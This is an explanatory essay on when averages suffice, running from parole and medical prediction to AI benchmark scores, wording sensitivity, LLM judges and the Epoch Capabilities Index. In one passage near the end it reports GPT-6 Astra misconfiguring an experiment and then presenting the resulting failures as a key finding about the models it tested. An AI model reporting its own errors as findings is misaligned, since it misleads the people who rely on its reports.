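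*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) uses this kind of argument to explain why simple rules so often predict as well as experts. The psychologist Paul Meehl drew attention to this pattern in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, where he compared two methods of using the same information. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines both. In the clinical method, people think the case over informally and perhaps discuss it. In the mechanical method, they follow a fixed procedure, such as an equation.

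The earliest comparison Meehl found was by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who studied parole in Illinois in the 1920s. Burgess gave each prisoner one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared his rule with two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men. Predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 85% and 80% of the time for the psychiatrists, and 86% for the rule. Predictions of a violation were right 30% and 51% of the time for the psychiatrists, and 51% for the rule. The rule was only about as accurate as the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction, but it made a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer that they were uncertain.

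Later reviews found the same pattern on a larger scale. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. In Recht's breakdown of its 136 comparisons, the mechanical method was clearly better than the experts in 46%, about equal in 48%, and clearly worse in under 6%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) reviewed 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

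Recht concludes that statistical rules win almost by definition once people agree to judge predictions by their average score. This is true of the best possible rule, which can't do worse than an expert with the same information. Real rules estimate their rates from past cases and may get them wrong, so the studies were needed to show that they are usually good enough.

Statistical rules are good enough for a limited set of problems. Meehl considered only predictions with a few possible outcomes, based on information that could be put into a standard form, and he thought open-ended questions required experts. An expert may also have to collect the information, for example by observing how a patient behaves. Rules also go out of date. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades although they lose their value within years. A rule that predicts who will break parole doesn't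 show what would help them keep it, which is the kind of knowledge Bernard wanted.

### The professor with a broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which anyone should overrule the statistics. A professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this week he has broken his leg, so the chance that he will go is close to zero. Nobody needs figures for professors with broken legs to know this, because it is obvious how a broken leg keeps someone at home. The 90% figure doesn't account for the injury because broken legs are too rare to appear in the professor's record.

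Experts may be tempted to see too many "broken leg" exceptions to a rule. For example, a rule might give the right yes-or-no answer in 80% of cases, and an expert might reverse it in 20 cases out of 100. If the rule is also right in 80% of those 20 cases, the expert gets only four of them right, and overall accuracy falls from 80% to 68%. Reversing the rule improves accuracy only if the rule would have been wrong in more than half of the cases the expert picks.

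Meehl therefore wanted to count how often clinicians were right when they said a case was different. If they did worse than the table in those cases too, he thought we should ignore them. "Always the actuary will have the final word," he wrote. This is fair for hunches, but we don't need such a count to make an exception for a broken leg, because we already know its effects.

### Which group a case belongs to

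The broken leg moves the professor's Friday from the group of his ordinary Fridays to a group with a different rate. Every case belongs to many groups, and their rates often disagree. Philosophers call the group from which you take a probability the "reference class", and the difficulty of choosing one the "reference class problem".

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates this problem with a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people there, only 10 paid to get in. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% if you go by the whole crowd, 33% by the Canadians and 10% by the Scouts.

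These particular numbers happen to be enough to work out whether Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians would make 11 payers, but only 10 people paid, so one payer must be both a Scout and a Canadian. Alfred is the only person who is both, so he must have paid. If 20 people had paid, the puzzle would work as intended. The three rates would be 98%, 33% and 10%, and you could not work out from the counts whether Alfred had paid.

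Using the narrowest group doesn't solve the problem, because Alfred is the only member of his. Real patients also quickly end up in groups of one. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have more than a million combinations, so a million patients would average about one per combination. The square-root rule also means that small groups give poor estimates. If the true death rate is 1%, an estimate from 100 people has a typical error about as large as the rate itself.

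A doctor who refuses to use averages still has to choose a group of past patients to learn from. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill asked in 1952 how, if every patient is unique, anyone could base a treatment on what had happened to other patients. He pointed out that clinicians choose treatments they have seen work before, sometimes in only two or three cases. Those remembered cases are also a reference class, usually a small one that was not carefully chosen.

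Redefining probability doesn't remove the need to choose a reference class either. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the problem affect all the main interpretations of probability, including the view that it is a degree of belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) applies this argument to medicine. A doctor can call a patient's 30% risk a degree of belief, but still has to decide which facts about the patient should determine it.

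Bernard would define the group by the conditions that decide the outcome. This works once someone has found those conditions, as with scabies. Until then doctors still have to treat people, and sometimes identifying the conditions costs more than it is worth. If a £20 drug is useless but harmless for 5% of patients, and a £200 test can identify them, testing 1,000 patients would cost £200,000 and save £1,000 worth of the drug. If the drug killed those 50 patients, the test would be well worth the money.

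The choice of group also matters less when you make many predictions. Suppose two statistical models predict each patient's risk of returning to hospital, and their average predictions for the same 1,000 patients are 30% and 10%. Counting how many return will show that at least one model is wrong, and you can then correct it. Roth and Tolbert show that repeating this process removes any large disagreement that affects many people. The process can't settle a disagreement about Alfred alone, and two models that agree may both be missing a condition that nobody recorded.

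More data also allow narrower groups. Cournot thought the most important goal of statistics was to investigate causes, and he advised statisticians to use what they already knew about the subject to divide their cases further as observations accumulated.

### A test for when an average suffices

Four questions can help you decide whether to rely on an average:

1. Does the decision depend on a total? If so, the mean is usually enough, unless one shared cause could affect most of the cases at once.
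2. If the decision is about one case, how reliable is that case's own record? The larger its error compared with the real differences between cases, the more weight the group deserves.
3. Does this case have a condition that you know changes the outcome, because someone has tested its effect or because the mechanism is clear? If so, the average over cases without it is the wrong one.
4. Could finding another condition change the decision, and would the improvement justify the cost? If not, use the average you have.

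## What a single AI benchmark score averages over

Companies and researchers often compare AI systems by their benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and the score is usually the percentage of items a system gets right. Someone who picks a system because it scores 80% is relying on an average, much like a doctor who relies on the overall result of a trial.

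*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) argues against reporting only an aggregate score. Its main example is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. The program misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, so its overall accuracy depended on who was in the test. If the test had contained only these two groups, the program would have scored 82% with equal numbers of each and 96% with nine lighter-skinned men for every darker-skinned woman.

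They also described a breast cancer screening system that did better overall than six radiologists but missed some cancers that all six had found. A hospital that knew only the overall result would have little reason to keep a radiologist working alongside the system.

The systems in these examples are long out of date, but researchers score newer ones in much the same way. A language model's score depends on how the question is worded, how the model happens to answer and how the answer is marked, as well as on the choice of items. The model receives a prompt, which is the whole text of the question and any instructions. The same question can be worded in many ways, called formulations. Each time the model answers is a run, and two runs of the same prompt can give different answers. A simple program can mark multiple-choice items, but for essays or computer code, researchers often use another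 language model as an automated judge.

Let *Y*(*i*, *f*, *r*, *j*) be the mark that judge *j* gives to run *r* of formulation *f* of item *i*, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Ideally, a score would be the mean of *Y* over all four. A typical published score averages only over the *n* items, with one formulation, one run and one judge for each:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ *Y*(*i*, *f*ᵢ, 1, *j*).

If the wordings and runs affect different items in different directions, their effects largely cancel and *S* is close to the full mean. But if one wording or one judge shifts all the marks in the same direction, adding items doesn't correct the error, as with the astronomer's bent telescope. Even a perfectly accurate *S* doesn't show which items a model can be trusted with.

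### Subject areas

In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) proposed a measure called HARMONY, which is meant to show how well a model's score represents its performance across a benchmark's subject areas. They first group items by the similarity of the model's predictions, meaning which tokens it gives high probability to as it processes each item's correct answer. Items on related subjects usually end up in the same group.

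Let *w*ᵢ be a group's share of the items, *a*ᵢ the model's accuracy in that group and μ its overall accuracy. Each of the *k* groups gets a weight *p*ᵢ proportional to

*w*ᵢ exp(−((*a*ᵢ − μ)/*b*)²),

scaled so that the weights add up to 1. A group counts for more if it is large and if the model's accuracy there is close to the overall figure. The constant *b* determines how close is close enough. It depends on how much the group accuracies typically differ, and is at least 2 percentage points. HARMONY is then

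*H* = −(Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ) / log *k*,

which is 1 when all the weights are equal and close to 0 when one group has nearly all the weight. Here are four invented results for a benchmark with four groups.

| Group sizes | Accuracy in each group | Overall accuracy | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 70%, 70%, 70%, 70% | 70% | 1.00 |
| 25% each | 60%, 60%, 60%, 20% | 50% | 0.79 |
| 25% each | 90%, 90%, 50%, 50% | 70% | 1.00 |
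| 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 70%, 70%, 70%, 70% | 70% | 0.42 |

The first two results are what you would want. The group at 20% is so far from the mean that it gets practically no weight, and the other three share the weight equally, which gives a HARMONY of log 3/log 4 = 0.79. But the model with accuracies of 90% and 50% gets a perfect value because all four groups are 20 points from the mean and so get equal weights, even though its score of 70% matches none of them. The last model's score matches every group exactly, yet its HARMONY is low because one group is much larger than the others.

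So HARMONY can be wrong in both directions, and it is safest to read it alongside the group sizes and accuracies. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend it as a supplement to that breakdown, though someone who has the breakdown may not need HARMONY as well.

The researchers calculated HARMONY for 36 openly available models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found large differences between the benchmarks. To see whether these differences matter, they removed items that were very similar to others, which makes the groups more even in size. The models' accuracy hardly changed on benchmarks with high HARMONY, such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but it often changed significantly on those with low HARMONY, such as PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research. They had first removed more items from the low-HARMONY benchmarks, which could have caused the difference, but the pattern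 was the same when they removed an equal share from each. Removing items from an oversized group changes the score only if the model does better or worse on them than on the rest, so the low values often did reflect real differences in performance, despite the flaws in the formula.

Breaking a score down by subject quickly produces small groups of questions. On college physics questions, Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 69.6% and the 4-billion-parameter version scored 58.8%. Yet the smaller model led in special relativity, by 71.4% to 57.1%, and in electromagnetism, by 83.3% to 66.7%. These percentages would match five right answers against four, out of seven questions in special relativity and six in electromagnetism. If the groups were that small, each lead rests on a single question.

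The models in this study had at most 70 billion parameters and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Model size is a poor guide to how evenly those newer models would perform across subject areas, because larger models performed more evenly in the Gemma and OLMo families but less evenly in the Llama and Qwen families.

### One question in many wordings

A model can also get the same item right or wrong depending on how it is worded. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues measured this in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (October 2026). They define an item's accessibility, *A*, as the probability that a model answers it correctly when the wording is chosen at random from formulations with the same meaning, and they estimate it as the share of tested wordings that the model answers correctly.

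Two measures describe what happens when a model faces *k* different wordings of an item:

- **Access@*k*** is the chance that it succeeds at least once, or the mean of 1 − (1 − *A*)^*k* over all items.
- **Reliable@*k*** is the chance that it succeeds every time, or the mean of *A*^*k*.

Suppose two models both average 60% on a benchmark when each item is asked in many wordings. The first gets 60% of the items right in every wording and the rest wrong in every wording. The second has an independent 60% chance of getting any item right in any wording. Over five wordings, the second model gets 99% of items right at least once (1 − 0.4⁵) but only 8% right every time (0.6⁵), while both figures are 60% for the first. A programmer who can test each answer and try again should therefore prefer the second model, while a company that sends the answers straight to its customers should prefer the first.

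For two wordings, the trade-off is exact. An item's contributions to the two measures add up to

1 − (1 − *A*)² + *A*² = 2*A*,

so Access@2 and Reliable@2 always sum to twice the mean accessibility. If two models have the same mean, any lead in one measure is an equally large deficit in the other. (Reliable@2 is the share of items that succeed twice, so it equals the squared mean plus the variance, as it did for people with two headaches.) For more than two wordings the sum is no longer fixed, but the same pattern holds. At equal means, a model whose accessibilities are spread further towards 0 and 1 has the higher Reliable@*k* and the lower Access@*k*.

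Faghih and colleagues used a language model to reword the items of six benchmarks and other models to discard rewordings that changed the meaning. They kept items with at least five usable wordings (typically seven to ten) and tested 18 to 21 models on each benchmark. The table gives the median across models.

| Benchmark | Score on original wording | Right in every wording | Right in at least one | Depends on wording |
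|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% | 37.0% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% | 23.6% |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% | 23.5% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% | 19.7% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 6.0% |

For any one model, the last column is the difference between the two before it. The medians don't subtract exactly because the median model differs between columns, much as with Cournot's triangles, whose sides are averaged separately. SimpleQA has the lowest figure only because most models failed most of its items in every wording.

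Human annotators agreed with the automatic check on 97 to 98% of the wordings they reviewed, but a single bad rewording can make an item look sensitive to wording. If 2.3% of the GSM8K rewordings changed the question, about 13% of items with six rewordings would contain at least one that did. Not all of these would change the model's mark, but they could account for a noticeable part of the 19.7% on GSM8K and much less of the 55% on TruthfulQA. On the other hand, testing more wordings can only increase the share of items whose outcome varies.

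Rerunning a model on the same prompt can also change its answers, so the researchers compared the effect of rerunning with that of rewording. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, seven wordings of each item and ran each wording five times. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers disagreed more often when the wordings differed. On TruthfulQA, for example, one of a Qwen3 model's two answers was right and the other wrong in 6.6% of comparisons with the same wording and 17.2% with different wordings. So someone who tests reliability by repeating one prompt will usually overestimate it.

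### Near-tied models that change places

These differences matter most when two models have similar averages. Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of models whose mean accessibilities were within 2 percentage points of each other. In 62 of those pairs (53%), one model more often succeeded with at least one of five wordings, while the other more often succeeded with all five.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because two models with exactly the same average over two wordings must each lead on one of them, unless they tie on both. The size of the reversals is more informative than their number. In 11 pairs, the models differed by more than 2 points on both wordings, and in 8 of those pairs both differences were statistically significant.

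Models with nearly equal averages sometimes differed widely on other measures. On MMLU, two versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters had mean accessibilities within 0.1 points of each other. The older one was 10.0 points ahead in Reliable@5, which requires all five wordings to succeed, and 9.3 points behind in Access@5, which requires only one. On BFCL, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini nearly tied on average with the second-smallest Qwen3 model, which has only 1.7 billion parameters. GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead in Reliable@5 and 6.8 points behind in Access@5.

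Ordinary accuracy doesn't settle such comparisons either. In 40 of 164 pairs of models with scores within 3 points of each other, the higher-scoring model had fewer items that it got right in all wordings. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of those 40 pairs.

The same method shows how much changes when developers alter a model. The six Qwen3 models in the study can answer directly or write out their reasoning first. Turning reasoning on lowered their MMLU accuracy by an average of 3.0 points, but 25% of the items became more accessible and 32% became less accessible. The share of items that the models got right in every wording fell by 10.9 points.

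The average of 3.0 points also combined models whose accuracy changed in opposite directions. The version with 8 billion parameters gained 6.2 points, while the one with 32 billion lost 7.1. Although the smaller model's accuracy rose, the share of items it answered correctly in every wording fell by 4.4 points.

Some of the changes in individual items must be noise. When the researchers reran four models on GSM8K without changing anything, the estimated accessibility of 5.5 to 11.6% of items still changed. They didn't rerun the models on MMLU, where the figure may well be higher because more items are borderline. Turning on reasoning changed the estimate for 27% of GSM8K items, clearly more than a rerun did.

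GPT-5.4-Mini was the newest model tested, and by late 2026 the strongest models were well ahead of it. Stronger models may depend less on wording. On GSM8K, each step up in size within a model family raised the share of items answered correctly in every wording by more than it raised accuracy. But the Qwen3 results on MMLU suggest that not every improvement has this effect.

### When wording matters, and when it doesn't

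The effect of a change in wording depends heavily on the task. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) moved the instruction in a prompt from beside the question to before the text to be classified. On two tasks with short texts, sorting news items by topic and deciding whether a film review is positive, this lowered the accuracy of all five models they tested by 6 to 47 points. One of Google's Gemma models fell from 92% to 49% on the film reviews, no better than chance.

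The same change moved accuracy by only about 6 points at most on two benchmarks of harder questions, ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro. On MMLU-Pro the models were right less than 30% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, is better evidence that the position of the instruction can be unimportant, because most of the models got more than 70% right.

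Some apparent effects of prompt wording come from how the answers are scored. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked the models to reason before answering the science questions in ARC-Challenge, accuracy appeared to fall from 71–90% to 10–20%. Their scoring program looked for the correct letter only at the start of the response or of its last line, but a model that writes out its reasoning may put the letter elsewhere. A different scoring program removed most of the drop.

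These models all had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, a size meant for laptops and phones, so the results are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would respond. Within this range, larger models were not reliably less sensitive to the prompt.

### Judges and repeated runs

When a language model does the marking, its verdicts add another source of variation. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, studied this with Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult coding and maths prompts. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, had each answered every prompt once. Yorke kept these answers fixed and varied only the judge that chose the better one. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the average of its two verdicts counted as a win, a loss or a tie.

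In May 2026, Yorke replaced the usual judge, GPT-4.1, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The total score moved by 0.18 points on a 100-point scale, but the outcome changed on 38.3% of items.

About half as many outcomes would have changed anyway. When GPT-4.1 judged the same answers again in August with the same instructions, about 19% of outcomes differed from those in May. In October, Yorke ran a fixed version of GPT-4.1 three times in one day, at a setting meant to make it always choose the most probable next token. On average, 21.2% of outcomes still changed between runs, and the totals were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. So the movement of 0.18 points was smaller than a repeat with the same judge can produce, and its exact size was partly luck.

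Most of the changes were into or out of a tie. Gemini picked the opposite winner from GPT-4.1 on 7.9% of items, compared with about 1.7% when GPT-4.1 judged the items again. This gap is better evidence of real disagreement between the judges than the 38.3%, because a slight change in a close verdict can create or break a tie.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 35.0% of outcomes, slightly fewer than Gemini, but lowered the total by 3.97 points. The total depends on whether the changes favour one side, so it doesn't show how many outcomes changed.

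A judge can also give consistent verdicts that are wrong. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without any reasoning, and dropped some other instructions, only 5.6% of outcomes changed on a rerun. But the judge called 43.5% of items a tie, up from 18.5%. Yorke had almost no independently checked answers, so Yorke couldn't tell which setup was more accurate.

The benchmark's results are probably more stable for models that differ more in ability. Yorke chose this pair because the two were nearly evenly matched, so many verdicts were close. A rerun changed the outcome 43% of the time when the judge had called an item a tie, compared with about 5% for the clearest wins and losses. The judges and the models they judged were all from 2025, so they too are well behind the best of late 2026. A stronger judge might be more consistent, but it would probably also be comparing stronger answers, whose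 faults are harder to find.

### Why totals and rankings stay steady

The total can stay nearly the same while individual outcomes change, because the changes mostly cancel. Between the first two October runs, 105 items changed outcome: 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. If each change is equally likely to go either way, the square-root rule gives a typical imbalance of about 10 items, compared with the actual imbalance of 7.

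The effects of changes in wording often cancel in the same way. In a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) compared phrasings across four models and found that, on average, 54% of the variability on individual items came from how a particular phrasing combined with a particular item. A phrasing that hurts one item may help another, so few phrasings are best or worst for every item. Moving the instruction had such a large effect on Karmakar and Chatterjee's short texts because it hurt far more items than it helped.

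This cancelling is the main reason model rankings are usually stable. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on five rewordings of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. The average model gave more than one answer to 15 to 30% of the questions, yet the ranking of the models barely changed. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at least 95% of pairs kept their order.

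This is good evidence that one wording is enough for choosing between models of clearly different ability. But the 34 models ranged from 24% accuracy, about what guessing would give, to 87%, and rewording is unlikely to reverse a gap that wide. The few pairs that swapped places were probably close together, and buyers often choose among close competitors. Faghih and colleagues found the same stability. Ranking the models by accuracy and by mean accessibility gave almost the same order, with a tau of 0.90 to 0.99. But ranking them by how many items they got right in every wording, and by how many they got right in at least one, gave orders that agreed much less, with a tau of 0.56 to 0.85.

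Repeating the judging can also move a model several places in the ranking when other models have similar scores. Yorke used the benchmark's published judgments to compare GPT-4.1 mini with 27 other models. It ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in the three identical October runs.

Lunardi and colleagues also found that most models scored lower on the rewordings than on the original questions, including 28 of the 34 on MMLU. The researchers suspected that the models had seen the original questions during training, because the drop seemed more common on older benchmarks, but with only six benchmarks the trend was not statistically significant. Some rewordings may also have been faulty, since a language model wrote them and the researchers had not yet checked them by hand. All the models dated from 2024 or earlier.

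Among the models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate. The weakest had nearly identical scores on each benchmark, as they would if they always chose the same option. A model that did so would be perfectly consistent however the questions were worded. Among the larger models, consistency and accuracy rose together.

Differences between prompts can cancel out in an average, but that doesn't help a person whose prompts all have the same problem. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite the prompts of three benchmarks in the styles of 1,200 imaginary people, who differed in age, education, native language and interests. They discarded versions that had lost information needed to answer. Most of the styles lowered the scores of the ten models they tested compared with standard American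 English, and some styles led to low scores on nearly every model. If real people who write in these styles get worse answers, they get them every day and on every subject, and a score averaged over many styles would not show it. Finding out would require prompts from real people, because a language model's imitation of a teenager or a Spanish speaker may differ from how such people write.

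## One number for a whole AI system

A capability index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A few days later, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as Fable 5.2.

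These figures show which systems are ahead, but not what a system that scores 174 can do or whether two systems with the same score can do the same things.

### Putting 41 benchmarks on one scale

You can't simply average a model's published scores, because companies test their models on different benchmarks. A strong model that has only taken a hard test may have an average of 27%, while a weaker one that has only taken an easy test has 82%. Schools face the same problem when students sit different exams. Epoch's solution, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes, comes from educational testing and is called item response theory. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

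1/(1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Suppose the easy test has a difficulty of 130, the hard one has a difficulty of 160, and both have a slope of 0.1. The strong model's 27% on the hard test then corresponds to a capability of 150, and the weaker model's 82% on the easy test to 145.

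Nobody knows the difficulties beforehand, so Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores. This works because many models have been tested on more than one benchmark. If the same models do much worse on one than on another, the first must be harder. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations.

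The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. How much a point changes a model's expected score depends on the benchmark. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty, but their slopes, which measure how steeply expected scores rise with the index, are 0.21 and 0.08. If a model improves from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Epoch calls an index value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores.

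The size of a gap also depends on the assumed formula. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and stretch one part of the scale more than another. So the claim that 174 is better than 169 is safer than the claim that this five-point gap equals a five-point gap lower down.

Small gaps between scores may not last. Epoch first gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. By November it had raised that score to 169, presumably because of new test results. The three-point increase was larger than the original lead.

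### The case for one number

Ho and colleagues wrote that a single number "of course" can't capture everything a model can do, but they used one because it was the simplest approach. Their capability estimates accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in models' scores for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. These percentages are somewhat inflated because the estimates were based on the same scores. Still, models that do well on one benchmark clearly tend to do well on others.

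The index also predicted models' time horizons, which were measured separately. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. The capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare. Combining benchmarks probably helps for the same reason that averaging measurements of a star does. But newer models are better at nearly everything, so almost any two measures of progress will be closely related if the models span several years.

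The prediction errors show differences between models that a single number leaves out. Claude models did better than predicted on a benchmark of software problems and worse on one that requires interpreting images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark, and one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did worse than predicted on the software benchmark. Ho and colleagues saw this as weak evidence that the companies were optimising for different skills.

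The share of variation that a general factor explains also depends on which models you include. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of its general ability and an unrelated talent for that particular benchmark, and these talents have a standard deviation of 5 points. In a collection of old and new models, general ability might have a standard deviation of 15 points. The correlation between any two benchmarks is then

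*r* = 15²/(15² + 5²) = 0.9.

If every pair of *k* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the general factor explains (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the total variation, which is 91% for ten benchmarks with a correlation of 0.9. If we keep only the leading models, and their general ability has a standard deviation of 3 points, the correlation drops to 0.26 and the general factor's share to 34%, although the models are just as specialised as before.

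On the paper's original scale, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 were 1.05 apart. So the general factor is very useful for choosing a new model over one from several years ago, but much less useful for choosing between this year's best models, which is the choice most buyers face.

### Equal totals, opposite profiles

Even if one factor explained all the differences between models, each model could still be much better at some tasks than others. Suppose three models score 60%, 75% and 90% at writing code, and 20%, 35% and 50% at reading diagrams. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, but every model is 40 points worse at diagrams. As with the typists, a relation across individuals doesn't describe any one of them.

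The index can't show this kind of unevenness, because a benchmark on which every model does badly gets a high difficulty rating. Most people might find diagrams easy to read, but if every model read them badly, the result would appear in the index as a hard test rather than a shared weakness.

Models with opposite strengths can also get the same number. Here are three invented models, tested on two benchmarks with the same difficulty and slope.

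| Model | Maths | Software | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A and B must get the same index value because their scores on the two benchmarks are reversed. A mathematician should still choose A, and a programmer B. If a job needs both skills and success at each is independent, C succeeds 49% of the time, while A and B each succeed 45% of the time. Someone who can use A for the maths and B for the software would succeed 81% of the time. Two models with equal totals can therefore be much more useful together than alone if their strengths differ, which neither the mean nor the minimum shows.

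A mean lets a strength in one area offset a weakness in another. The minimum makes sense when one failure spoils the whole job, but it can understate a model's ability. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of ten areas, and each area has 100 questions, its lowest score will average about 74% just by chance. Adding areas can lower the minimum but never raise it. The minimum may also reflect a skill the user will never need.

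Real models have profiles like A and B, although less extreme. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1, using their original overall index values of 166 and 164. Epoch calculates separate indexes for maths and software. Astra's 170 in maths was a record, but Fable led in software by 167 to 164. A company that wanted a programming assistant and went by the overall index would have picked the wrong model. Near the middle of the scale, that three-point gap in software corresponds to about 16 percentage points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and about 6 on one like WeirdML.

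Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found something similar with the next version. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on their benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, but did badly at software engineering. They had chosen fields where they thought advanced AI was most valuable, such as chip design and finance, and left out others, such as government and real estate, so a different choice of fields could have produced a different winner.

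### Two leaders that still fail the job

Epoch also tried the leading models on work that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would still have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

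A high average across a task's requirements can overstate an AI system's success, because the task may need all of them met, just as a 40-digit answer is right only if every digit is. The requirements also differ in importance. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A reviewer could tick off many items on a checklist for that report and still have to reject its conclusion.

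In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for employees.

This is a useful check on the index, but it may make the models look worse than they are. Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. Dropping tasks once a model masters them partly explains why no model passes the rest. The tasks also come from one small organisation, so a law firm or a hospital might get quite different results.

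### How fast the frontier is moving

People also use the index to judge how quickly AI is improving, usually by plotting the best score achieved so far. That line can differ in shape from every individual company's progress. A comment from late 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by a pseudonymous blogger, points out that the line became about twice as steep in 2024, when models that reason before answering appeared. But only OpenAI's models had started improving faster. Anthropic's did so in late 2025, also by a factor of about two, and then took the lead.

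Many people attributed the second speed-up to AI helping to develop AI. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale training in reasoning later than OpenAI did. The data are sparse and noisy, and both causes could have contributed. The best-so-far line can't separate them because it switches from one company to the other.

### The number that would trigger a limit

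In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a more consequential use for a single measurement than ranking. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published measurements of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued that developers should adopt perplexity as a shared metric. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how smart AI gets, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

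Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the correct token at position *i*, then over *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ.

This is the mean loss that researchers plot during training, and lower is better. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce breakthroughs in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the correct token (the geometric mean) was 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

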